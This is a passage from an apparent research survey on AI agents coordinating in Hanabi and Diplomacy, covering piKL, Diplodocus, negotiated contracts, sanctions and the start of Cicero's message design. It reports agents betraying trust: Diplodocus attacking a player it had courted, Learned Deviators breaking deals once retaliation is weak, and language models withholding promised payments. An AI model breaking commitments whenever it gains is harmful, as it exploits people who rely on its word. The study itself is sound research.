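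| Skill, as the players rated themselves | Players | Average score with a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the piKL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All, including two newcomers | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent outperformed human experts as a partner for this mixed group. The evidence is weak, because the 2.6-point gap is less than 1.5 times its standard error if the scores are independent. The results by skill level are more informative. Experts did far better with each other than with either agent, probably because they knew the same conventions. That knowledge may have been of little use with beginners, or even harmful, since a beginner who doesn't know a convention will misread hints that rely on it.

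In another test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the simpler one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Neither test included a question about how much people trusted the agents.

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial substitutes for human players. Clones trained only to imitate people were too unreliable. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. Further training through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour, cut all these rates to below 0.4%. The finished substitutes still predicted 63% of human moves in two-player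 games and gave hints about as often as people did.

Entrants to the challenge receive 3,079 human games for training and one run of 1,000 test games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the organisers' server. In the initial two-player results, a level-4 off-belief agent came first with an average of 21.04, without learning from any human games. The best method that used the supplied games scored 19.41, and other-play scored 13.91. In a shorter test, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when given a written description of human conventions.

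Nobody had yet tested the proxies by having people play with them. The proxies also represent a particular community, because their training games come from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a large written collection of strategies. The two-player games the organisers released average 23.37 points, whereas the Board Game Arena games average 15.88. An agent that does well with these proxies might still do badly with a beginner.

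### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on text about Hanabi and its conventions, so they may not need to invent their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Most of these models played better when the prompt listed which cards each player could still be holding.

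Teams that mixed models scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each achieved with copies of themselves. Their scores did not collapse as SAD's did. However, these scores include points that teams earned before losing all their lives, which is one reason DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with a copy of itself here and only 5.43 with the human proxies.

Models can still fail when they have to choose a convention themselves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested them on the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light "usually" means cat, while GPT-5.2 called it "natural" for a light to mean dog. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary but signalled anyway to avoid paying for the barrier. As a result, it coordinated well with itself but badly with others.

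GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the barrier about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. Otherwise it switched the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, had originally found the safe solution. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned more. All the models consistently chose the safe 5 points when the researchers gave them the same written principles for coordinating with strangers.

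The same researchers had models write complete programs for playing such games, but these also failed when paired with programs from separate runs. In late November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked each model for a program that would work with independently written partners, and gave it up to two hours to write the program, test it in self-play and revise it. They started every run separately, with a differently worded prompt. The finished program then played without help from the model.

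Their tests used Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the basic H-Group conventions. Some of the models received a written description of those conventions. As in the challenge, a team that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Policy | Average score with itself | With separate runs | With human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
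|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

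The written conventions helped greatly in games with the Will-Hanabi bot but made no consistent difference with the human proxies. The off-belief agent did well with the proxies and very badly with the bot, even though both partners use H-Group conventions. The proxies may be easier to play with, because they respond to the whole history of a game and can adjust when a partner does something unexpected. If so, a high score with them is weaker evidence that an agent has learned people's conventions.

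For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play, penalizing it for departing from the moves the written program would make. The network took its conventions from the program and improved its play through practice. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot scores with a copy of itself (21.05).

The earlier failures involved older models and programs written in a single attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seemed essential for consistently good cross-play, though weaker models scored lower even when they could revise. The instructions also mattered. In a cooking game called Overcooked V2, the researchers asked some models to maximise their score with copies rather than strangers. The more capable models scored higher with copies but lost more points when paired with programs from other runs. Stronger models can write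 programs that work well with strangers, but they are also better at inventing private conventions if their instructions reward doing so.

The models may also have coordinated partly because they learned from similar text. The four main models scored 83% to 89% on a quiz about the basic H-Group conventions, but only 42% to 75% when applying the conventions to examples. This shared knowledge could help them play with people who know the same conventions, but none of these language-model experiments included people. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans.

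## Diplomacy without talk: predicting what people will do

A Diplomacy agent has to learn people's conventions, as a Hanabi agent does, but it also has to predict when those people will turn on it. In no-press Diplomacy, it has to do this from their moves alone. Players still signal through their orders. Paquette and colleagues describe players proposing an alliance by supporting another country's unit, or declaring war by placing their own units in threatening positions. Support lasts for one turn, and a player who gives it can attack the country it supported on the next.

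### DipNet: imitating people

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, a neural network, by behavioural cloning. Their dataset has 156,468 human games. Most were played with messages, but the dataset leaves the messages out. The network receives the board and the previous turn's orders, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. It chooses orders one unit at a time, so that a support order can match a move it has already chosen.

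On games it had not seen, DipNet predicted 61% of orders correctly when given the person's actual orders for the earlier units, and 47.5% when given only its own predictions of them. It predicted all of a country's orders correctly 23.5% of the time. It also played better than earlier programs, which followed hand-written rules. One DipNet among six copies of Albert, the best of those programs, won 28.9% of its games, while one Albert among six DipNets won 5.8%.

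Paquette and colleagues then trained a copy of DipNet further through self-play. They measured cooperation by how often an agent's support for another country was needed for the supported attack or defence to succeed. This share fell from 10.2% to 5.3% after self-play, even though the agent supported other countries slightly more often. The measure is rough, because support that changes nothing on the board can still be a useful signal. Among people, the share was 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% when they could exchange messages.

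### DORA: learning without people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, did without human games altogether. Their agent, DORA, started from random play and learned only through self-play. It has one network that estimates each country's final score from a position and another that proposes orders. On each turn in training, DORA:

1. samples likely orders for every country from the second network
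2. uses regret matching, the rule described in the poker section, to find an approximate equilibrium among those orders
3. changes the orders of a few neighbouring units to look for something better, and solves again if it finds it
4. plays the result and trains both networks on it.

The third step matters because a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, and the network may never propose the good ones.

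DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top players, after a correction for luck. Its policy was still some way from an equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

The results were very different in the seven-player game. The table shows one agent's average score when it plays against six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent by Gray and colleagues, searches one turn ahead using a model of human play.

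| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | The original DORA | 3.2% |
| A self-play agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

A group of DORA copies was very hard for an outsider to beat, but a single DORA among SearchBots scored below an equal share. Even another DORA did badly as the outsider among those copies. The likely reason is that support orders have to match the moves they support exactly. Suppose France has an army in Paris, Germany has one in Munich, and both want to drive an English army out of Burgundy. Either army can attack with the other's support, as long as both countries follow the same plan. If both attack, neither is strong enough, and if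 both give support, nobody moves. Copies of DORA have settled many such choices during training, just as self-play partners settled on a lever in the lever game.

Starting from human play helped a great deal, as the fifth row shows, but it did not keep the agent's play close to that of people. The researchers got their best results by never updating the human-trained network that proposed moves in the training games and stopping the training early. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) later found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that this agent predicted only 37.8% of human orders, and DORA 29.1%.

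### piKL: planning with a penalty for unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' own method is piKL, which Hu and colleagues later used in Hanabi. It starts from an anchor policy, τ, which is a model trained to imitate people. For each player it then looks for the policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ).

Here u(π) is the player's expected score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the anchor:

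KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows when π often chooses actions that people rarely choose.

At the best policy, the player cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand values for all the actions must be scaled to add up to one to give probabilities. The formula starts from how often people choose an action, then raises or lowers that probability according to what the action earns.

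Suppose a player can keep faith with an ally, for an expected score of 0.50, or attack the ally, for 0.60. In positions like this, people attack 10% of the time. The odds of an attack are then

(0.1/0.9) × exp(0.10/λ).

| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, while a small λ means the player chooses the higher-scoring option almost every time. The next table shows why 23% is the best compromise at λ = 0.1.

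| Policy | Expected score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.489 |
| Attack 10% of the time, as people do | 0.510 | 0 | 0.510 |
| Attack 23% of the time | 0.523 | 0.007 | 0.516 |
| Always attack | 0.600 | 0.230 | 0.370 |

In a real game, the value of an attack depends on what the other six players do. piKL therefore works in rounds, much like regret matching. In each round it samples an action for every player, updates the average score each action would have earned so far, and puts those averages into the formula. It considers up to 30 likely sets of orders per player, looks one turn ahead, and uses a network to estimate the final scores from there.

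Jacob and colleagues also prove that in the long run KL(π‖τ) is at most D/λ, where D is an upper limit on the player's reward. This bound is loose. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, but a player in the example who always attacks has a divergence of only 2.3.

In experiments at λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting people. A weak pull towards human play thus made the agent stronger, perhaps because it was planning around moves that its human-like opponents were likely to make.

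### Diplodocus: several kinds of player

With a single λ, piKL treats everyone as equally careful about their score. People differ in how much they calculate rather than play by habit, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution in a 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy. Their version, DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), draws a λ for each player in every round of planning and works out what a player with that λ would do. If half the players in the example had λ = 0.1 and half had λ = 0.01, the predicted chance of an attack would be about 62%.

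The agent can play differently from the people it predicts. During games, Diplodocus assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore allows for habit and error in other players, while habit has very little influence on its own orders. On the first turn, it uses λ = 0.01 for itself instead, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

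Diplodocus learned through self-play much as DORA did, but with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching and the same human anchor throughout. Its networks therefore learned to estimate the value of a position when the game continues between reasonably human-like players. The two versions, Diplodocus-Low (0.0001 and 0.1) and Diplodocus-High (0.01 and 0.1), are named after the values of λ used in training. During training, Diplodocus-High scored increasingly well against human-like agents and still predicted human moves well. Agents trained without the anchor drifted away from human play, including one that had started from it.

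BRBot takes a simpler approach and learns to score as well as possible against players who all act exactly like the imitation model. It can therefore learn to rely on the model's own mistakes, like the simpler Hanabi agent that trained with a clone of human players.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested BRBot, DORA and both versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The players had five minutes per turn and knew that one of their opponents was a program, but not which one. From game year 1909 onwards, each game could end at random, so that nobody could plan an attack for a known final turn. The organisers paid people by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

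| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% | 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of each player's opponents and the country the player was assigned.

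Diplodocus clearly did better than an equal share of 14.3%, and better than DORA. The tournament does not show that it was better than the best people or BRBot. Its lead over BRBot was at most four points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 5.7). An error by the contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

In games among AI agents, the gap was much wider, with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus and 18% for BRBot. However, five of the eight baseline agents in that test also used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

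DORA beat top players in the two-player game, but its 13% against people here was close to an equal share and no better than average. One expert who reviewed its games noted that, as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another saw it attack too many countries at once without considering that they would turn against it.

In that review, three expert players each read seven games by every agent, without knowing which agent was which, and chose the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low and one chose Diplodocus-High, for very different reasons. The first expert liked Diplodocus-Low partly because what made it change sides seemed predictable, which a human ally might exploit, and thought Diplodocus-High was "very much in it for itself". The second, who chose Diplodocus-High, called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". The experts read different games,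 so some of their disagreement may come from the games themselves. They also judged the agents from records, and choosing an ally is harder during a game.

BRBot's signals were less convincing because it offered support to nearly everyone. As one expert pointed out, the other players couldn't tell from these offers which of them it was trying to work with.

### Language models after Diplodocus

Meta's Cicero also used a form of piKL to choose its moves, and later work has applied the method to general-purpose language models. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) had DipNet play games and used piKL, with DipNet as the anchor, to work out better orders for the positions that arose. They then trained a language model to reproduce those orders one unit at a time. Against six DipNets, the finished agent scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without the extra training and 0.8% when it had to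 choose all its orders in a single step.

In a pool of AI agents, DipLLM scored an average of 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using messages or searching ahead. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They did not test it with people.

In one game, DipLLM played England and was in a standoff with France. Its armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French forces busy while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic, and it went on to conquer France. Xu and colleagues describe this as deception. It resembles a bluff in poker more than a betrayal, because the two countries were already enemies, so France had no reason to rely on England.

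More recent agents depend less on records of human play. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained a small language model on six games, including Diplomacy. A second model turns successful stretches of its past games into written instructions for later use. One instruction for Diplomacy is to probe the neighbours' intentions early and stop once at least three of them are clear. Wu and colleagues describe the agent as competitive with leading language models in the multiplayer games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary language models play the version with messages without any special training.

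### Does the anchor import people's betrayals?

People betray one another in Diplomacy, so a model of human play includes betrayal. Whether an agent copies this betrayal depends on λ. If attacking the ally in the example scored 0.40 instead of 0.60, the attack would hurt the agent, but an agent with λ = 1 would still attack 9% of the time because people sometimes do.

At the λ = 0.0001 that Diplodocus uses for its own moves, human habits barely affect what it chooses. If an attack raises its expected score by just 0.001, the odds of making it are multiplied by about 22,000. The agent then attacks more than 99% of the time, even if people would do so only one time in a hundred. If the attack lowers the score by the same amount, the agent almost never makes it, however common it is among people. The anchor therefore affects betrayal mainly through the agent's predictions, because an attack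 looks less profitable if the agent expects people to retaliate or stop cooperating.

The direction in which the divergence is measured also matters. Under piKL, a player who never attacks receives only a small penalty for being more loyal than people are (0.011 in the example). *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the same general idea to driving, but measures the divergence the other way round, as KL(τ‖π). That version penalises an agent for leaving out actions that people take, and the penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of taking such an action approaches zero. In Diplomacy, it would push an agent to betray its allies at least occasionally.

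Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, on a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres, which players would often treat as an act of war. But it then built fleets, which are little threat to Austria, and repeatedly supported his units in holding their positions. The support had no tactical purpose, and he read it as an offer of friendship. He began to cooperate and left himself "a little open to it", at which point it "immediately launched a crippling attack".

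This is one remembered game, and it doesn't establish that Diplodocus planned the attack when it offered support. The agent works out its orders afresh every turn, and one of the reviewing experts complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances just as often. Each offer may have been the best move at the time, and attacking may have become the best move only once Zijlstra was exposed. But the agent's networks also learned which positions lead to high scores, including those with a trusting, undefended neighbour, so it may have offered support because that led towards such a position. In either case, the agent learned from human data to use a signal that people trust, but its objective gave it no reason to honour that signal once an attack would score higher.

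Diplodocus did not attack at every opportunity. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High praised it for letting weak allies survive when its units were next to them and could easily have taken their supply centres. A fair test would compare how often the agent and people, in similar positions, attack a neighbour who has been supporting them.

The agent also took risks that relied on other players' restraint. Zijlstra recalls that when it played Germany, it often built fleets instead of armies and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. He thinks experienced players could raise their average scores by copying this opening, but he avoids it because it commits him to an ally before he knows who is friendly.

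## Commitment: agreements that either side can break

In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot communicate, so they have to guess from past moves whether a neighbour will help or attack. When players can communicate, they can agree on their moves in advance, but either side can break the agreement. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) measures what agents gain by making such agreements and by breaking them, then tests ways to make breaking them unprofitable.

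### What a contract contains

The agents don't write sentences to each other. They agree on contracts, which restrict the orders two players may give on the coming turn. If A_i is the set of all orders open to player i, and A_j the same for player j, a contract is a pair

D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i ⊆ A_i and R_j ⊆ A_j.

Player i breaks the contract by choosing orders outside R_i, the set the contract allows. Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of contract, one loose and one exact, each with its own procedure for reaching agreement.

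Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace. Each player decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the others, and two players are at peace if both propose it. A player breaks the peace by trying to move into a province the other occupies, by entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or by helping another unit to do either. Peace still allows many other moves, so France, for example, can mass armies on the German border without breaking its peace with Germany.

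A contract under the Propose-Choose protocol fixes every order that both players will give. Each player first offers one contract to each of the other six, then chooses one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. A lopsided offer will probably fail, because the other player can choose a better one from somebody else.

### How the agents find a deal

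All the agents use the same no-press program, which Anthony and colleagues trained first to imitate people and then to win through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). One of its networks proposes orders, and another estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times:

1. It samples orders for all seven players from the first network.
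2. For the two players in the contract, it rules out forbidden orders and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.
3. It works out the resulting positions and averages the second network's estimates.

The agent runs this simulation with and without a peace contract, and proposes the contract if it raises the agent's own chance of winning.

Exact plans are harder to search, because the two players' possible orders combine in far too many ways to check them all. The agent samples some orders for each side, keeps the most promising and considers every combination of them. It ranks these using the Nash bargaining product,

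(d_i − q_i)(d_j − q_j),

where d is a player's chance of winning with the deal and q is its chance without it. A deal that leaves either player worse off scores zero. Suppose both players have a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal, which is about one in seven.

| Deal | First player's chance | Second player's chance | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 |
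| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006 |

The agents prefer deal A, although deal B gives the two players a higher total (0.35 against 0.34). Deal B offers the second player so little that this player would probably choose another partner.

Each player's no-deal chance, q, depends on what other partners are offering. If a third player's offer raises the second player's q to 0.16, deal B would leave the second player worse off, and the product for deal A falls to 0.0003. A deal giving the first player 0.155 and the second 0.185 now has a higher product than deal A, about 0.0004, though its product would have been lower before the third player's offer. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the bargaining between every pair of players.

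### The gains from making and breaking deals

Most of the experiments put two kinds of agent in the same games, varied how many there were of each, and compared their win rates over 10,000 games. In the first experiments, where deals were binding, agents that could negotiate under Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. With peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often. Their advantage grew as more of the players could negotiate.

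The researchers then made the deals non-binding and introduced two kinds of deviator. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract itself if its best orders for doing so score higher than its best orders for keeping it. Simple Deviators clearly outperformed the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators did.

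Breaking a deal is so advantageous partly because the deal makes the partner predictable. If Germany agrees to send its army from Munich to Silesia, France knows that Munich will be empty and can move in from Burgundy.

These deviators break commitments, but they do not lie in the sense defined earlier. They negotiate exactly as the honest agents do and choose their orders only afterwards, so when they make a deal, they have no plan to break it. The "honesty" in the paper's title therefore means keeping agreements.

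### Shunning and sanctions

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. In both, an agent negotiates honestly until a partner breaks a deal with it, then treats that partner differently for the rest of the game. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with the deviator. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and chooses orders that maximise

V_i − αV_j,

where V_i is its own chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's, and α sets how much weight it puts on harming the deviator. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one set of orders would leave the agent with a 0.20 chance and the deviator with 0.30, while another would leave them with 0.18 and 0.22. The scores are −0.10 and −0.04, so the agent chooses the second set. It gives up 0.02 of its own chance to take 0.08 from the deviator.

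Shunning greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked even better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. Neither defence has a drawback among players who keep their deals, because it is never used.

Both defences are permanent. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier built agents that retaliate but then try to return to cooperation (*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, 2017). The threat of permanent punishment may deter a first breach more strongly, but after a breach the deviator has little reason to behave better towards that partner.

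### Keeping promises until it matters

Conditional Deviators break a deal for even a slight gain, so they provoke sanctions early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which waits for a good moment. It keeps every deal until two conditions hold:

- The immediate gain from breaking a deal is above a set threshold.
- The other players' ability to retaliate is below another threshold.

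The measure of retaliation is low if all the deviator's current partners are weak, or if one of them is its only serious rival, since that partner would be trying to stop it anyway. After the first breach, the agent behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair. The table shows the results for the best thresholds.

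| | Peace contracts | Exact plans |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1.7% is a relative lead, equivalent to the deviator winning about 14.5% of games when each Sanctioning Agent wins 14.2%. Random variation could produce a lead of that size over 40,000 games, so breaking deals gained the deviator little, if anything. The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a deal, but it tended to break deals when its rivals were already weak, so this doesn't show that the breaches caused the wins.

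A 99.8% record of keeping contracts overstates the Learned Deviator's reliability because it gives every contract equal weight. The agent broke its word when it had a lot to gain and its partners could do little about it. Kramár and colleagues point out that people also sometimes keep their promises in Diplomacy until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Random endings, like those in the Diplodocus tournament, would not necessarily stop a Learned Deviator, because it times its breach by the other players' strength rather than the date.

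### Why sanctions may not last

Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near equilibrium, meaning that an agent can still gain a little if it alone changes its policy. It might start breaking deals late in the game, as the Learned Deviator does, or stop punishing others. In the example above, punishing the breach lowers the agent's chance of winning by 0.02 and cannot undo the breach. An agent that stopped punishing would avoid this loss and still benefit from the deterrent that the others' sanctions provide.

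If the agents kept learning, more of them might therefore break deals. Punishing them all would do more harm to the punishers' own results, which would give the remaining punishers another reason to stop punishing. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a summary for general readers, suggests that playing repeatedly with the same partners, or keeping track of reputations, may be necessary to prevent this.

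### Would this work with people?

No people played in these experiments, and the agents had advantages they would not have with people. Every player used the same underlying networks, so the agents could predict one another unusually well. The last stage of training also did nothing to keep those networks close to human play.

The contracts were also easy to check, because Diplomacy reveals all orders at the end of the turn and a program can compare a player's orders with R_j. A person is more likely to promise something like "I'll help you in the north this year", which covers several turns and leaves room for honest disagreement. An agent that punished every apparent breach for the rest of the game could turn a misunderstanding into a war. Outside the game, a partner may never find out about a breach.

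Sanctions deter only those who expect them. The researchers chose the Learned Deviator's thresholds after hundreds of thousands of games against Sanctioning Agents, while a person might play only one. A Sanctioning Agent could announce that it retaliates, but nothing would bind it to do so. The person also has to decide whether to trust the agent, and its record is of limited help because a Learned Deviator behaves exactly like an honest negotiator until its first breach.

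### Making agreements bind

Another approach is to have the game enforce agreements. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a three-player game where each player starts with five chips. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third, but each would rather receive chips without giving any. Ordinary learning agents ended up throwing all their chips away. When the game enforced any contract that two agents both proposed, pairs of agents learned to form alliances.

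Hughes and colleagues also tried penalties for breaking a contract. These are harder to learn from, because an untrained agent often breaks contracts by accident and learns never to sign one. The researchers solved this by sometimes forcing agents to sign during training. The agents then learned to exchange chips, but less than when the game enforced contracts directly, probably because they still broke some contracts.

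Some useful actions benefit only other players, so a selfish agent would not agree to take them without getting something in return. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) gives the example of clearing trash in a game called Cleanup. It proposes a contract under which agents transfer rewards to one another for particular actions. Any agent can veto the contract.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes commitments conditional. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. The paper tests this in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With conditional commitments, an agent can offer to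 cooperate without risk, because the offer lapses if the other refuses. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation becomes one too, and the agents learned to reach it.

In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, either player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. No deal covering a single round helps both players, but if they take turns, each gains a point every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. Kramár and colleagues' contracts cover only one turn, so they can't guarantee that a favour will be returned later.

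All these methods need something to enforce the agreement. In principle, two programs could do without enforcement by reading each other's code before they act, as in the games described in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Each could then cooperate only if the other's code showed that it would too. But analysing opponents' code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a player might also change its code after the other has read it.

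### Language models and contracts

Language models can negotiate contracts in ordinary English, but the wording can cause new problems. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares, paying for each square with a chip of that colour. Neither player had chips of the other's colour, so they could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without enforcement, six models failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Players may have missed some of these payments because they had run out of chips.

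The researchers then let the players negotiate an enforced contract before they moved. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% with a contract in ordinary English, which another model interpreted on every turn. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few for the whole route. Players with English contracts made fewer of the extra deals they needed, often because they thought the contract was enough.

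Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested newer models on contracts that nobody enforced. A customer and a supplier alternated between payments and deliveries over 11 weeks. The models' partner was a program that kept the contract until it detected a breach and then stopped dealing, much like a Binary Negotiator. When told simply to maximise their own earnings, the models broke contracts with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

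GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest breach rate. It usually withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games. In one of them, it made deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty does not explain the breaches.

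Sajja and colleagues greatly reduced contract-breaking by telling the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. With these prompts, the models broke contracts in 2.8% to 13.1% of games. They also generally earned less, because breaking contracts had given them much of their advantage over a program that kept its contracts.

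## Honesty by design: how Cicero tied its messages to its plans

The agents that Kramár and colleagues built made formal contracts, and a program could check whether each side had kept them. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, makes its agreements with people in ordinary English. Its designers built it to write each message from the moves it is currently planning, so what it says about its next orders should be true when it says it. They gave it no rule that it must keep its agreements, and it can change its plans after sending a message or choose to say nothing.

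### One message, from plan to reply

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with an exchange in which Cicero plays England. Cicero has suggested that England and France both move into the English Channel, so that their fleets block each other and neither gets in. France refuses, because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero then works out a reply:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and the conversation. It estimates how likely each player is to give each set of orders, and France's answer makes a move to the Mid-Atlantic more likely.
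2. A version of piKL raises or lowers these probabilities according to what the orders would earn the player who gives them. It considers 35 sets of orders per player, and a further step allows for deals that other players may have made in private.
3. Cicero chooses the orders it will give and the orders it would like France to give. Together these form the intent of the message. Here, England's fleet goes from London to the North Sea and France's from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic.
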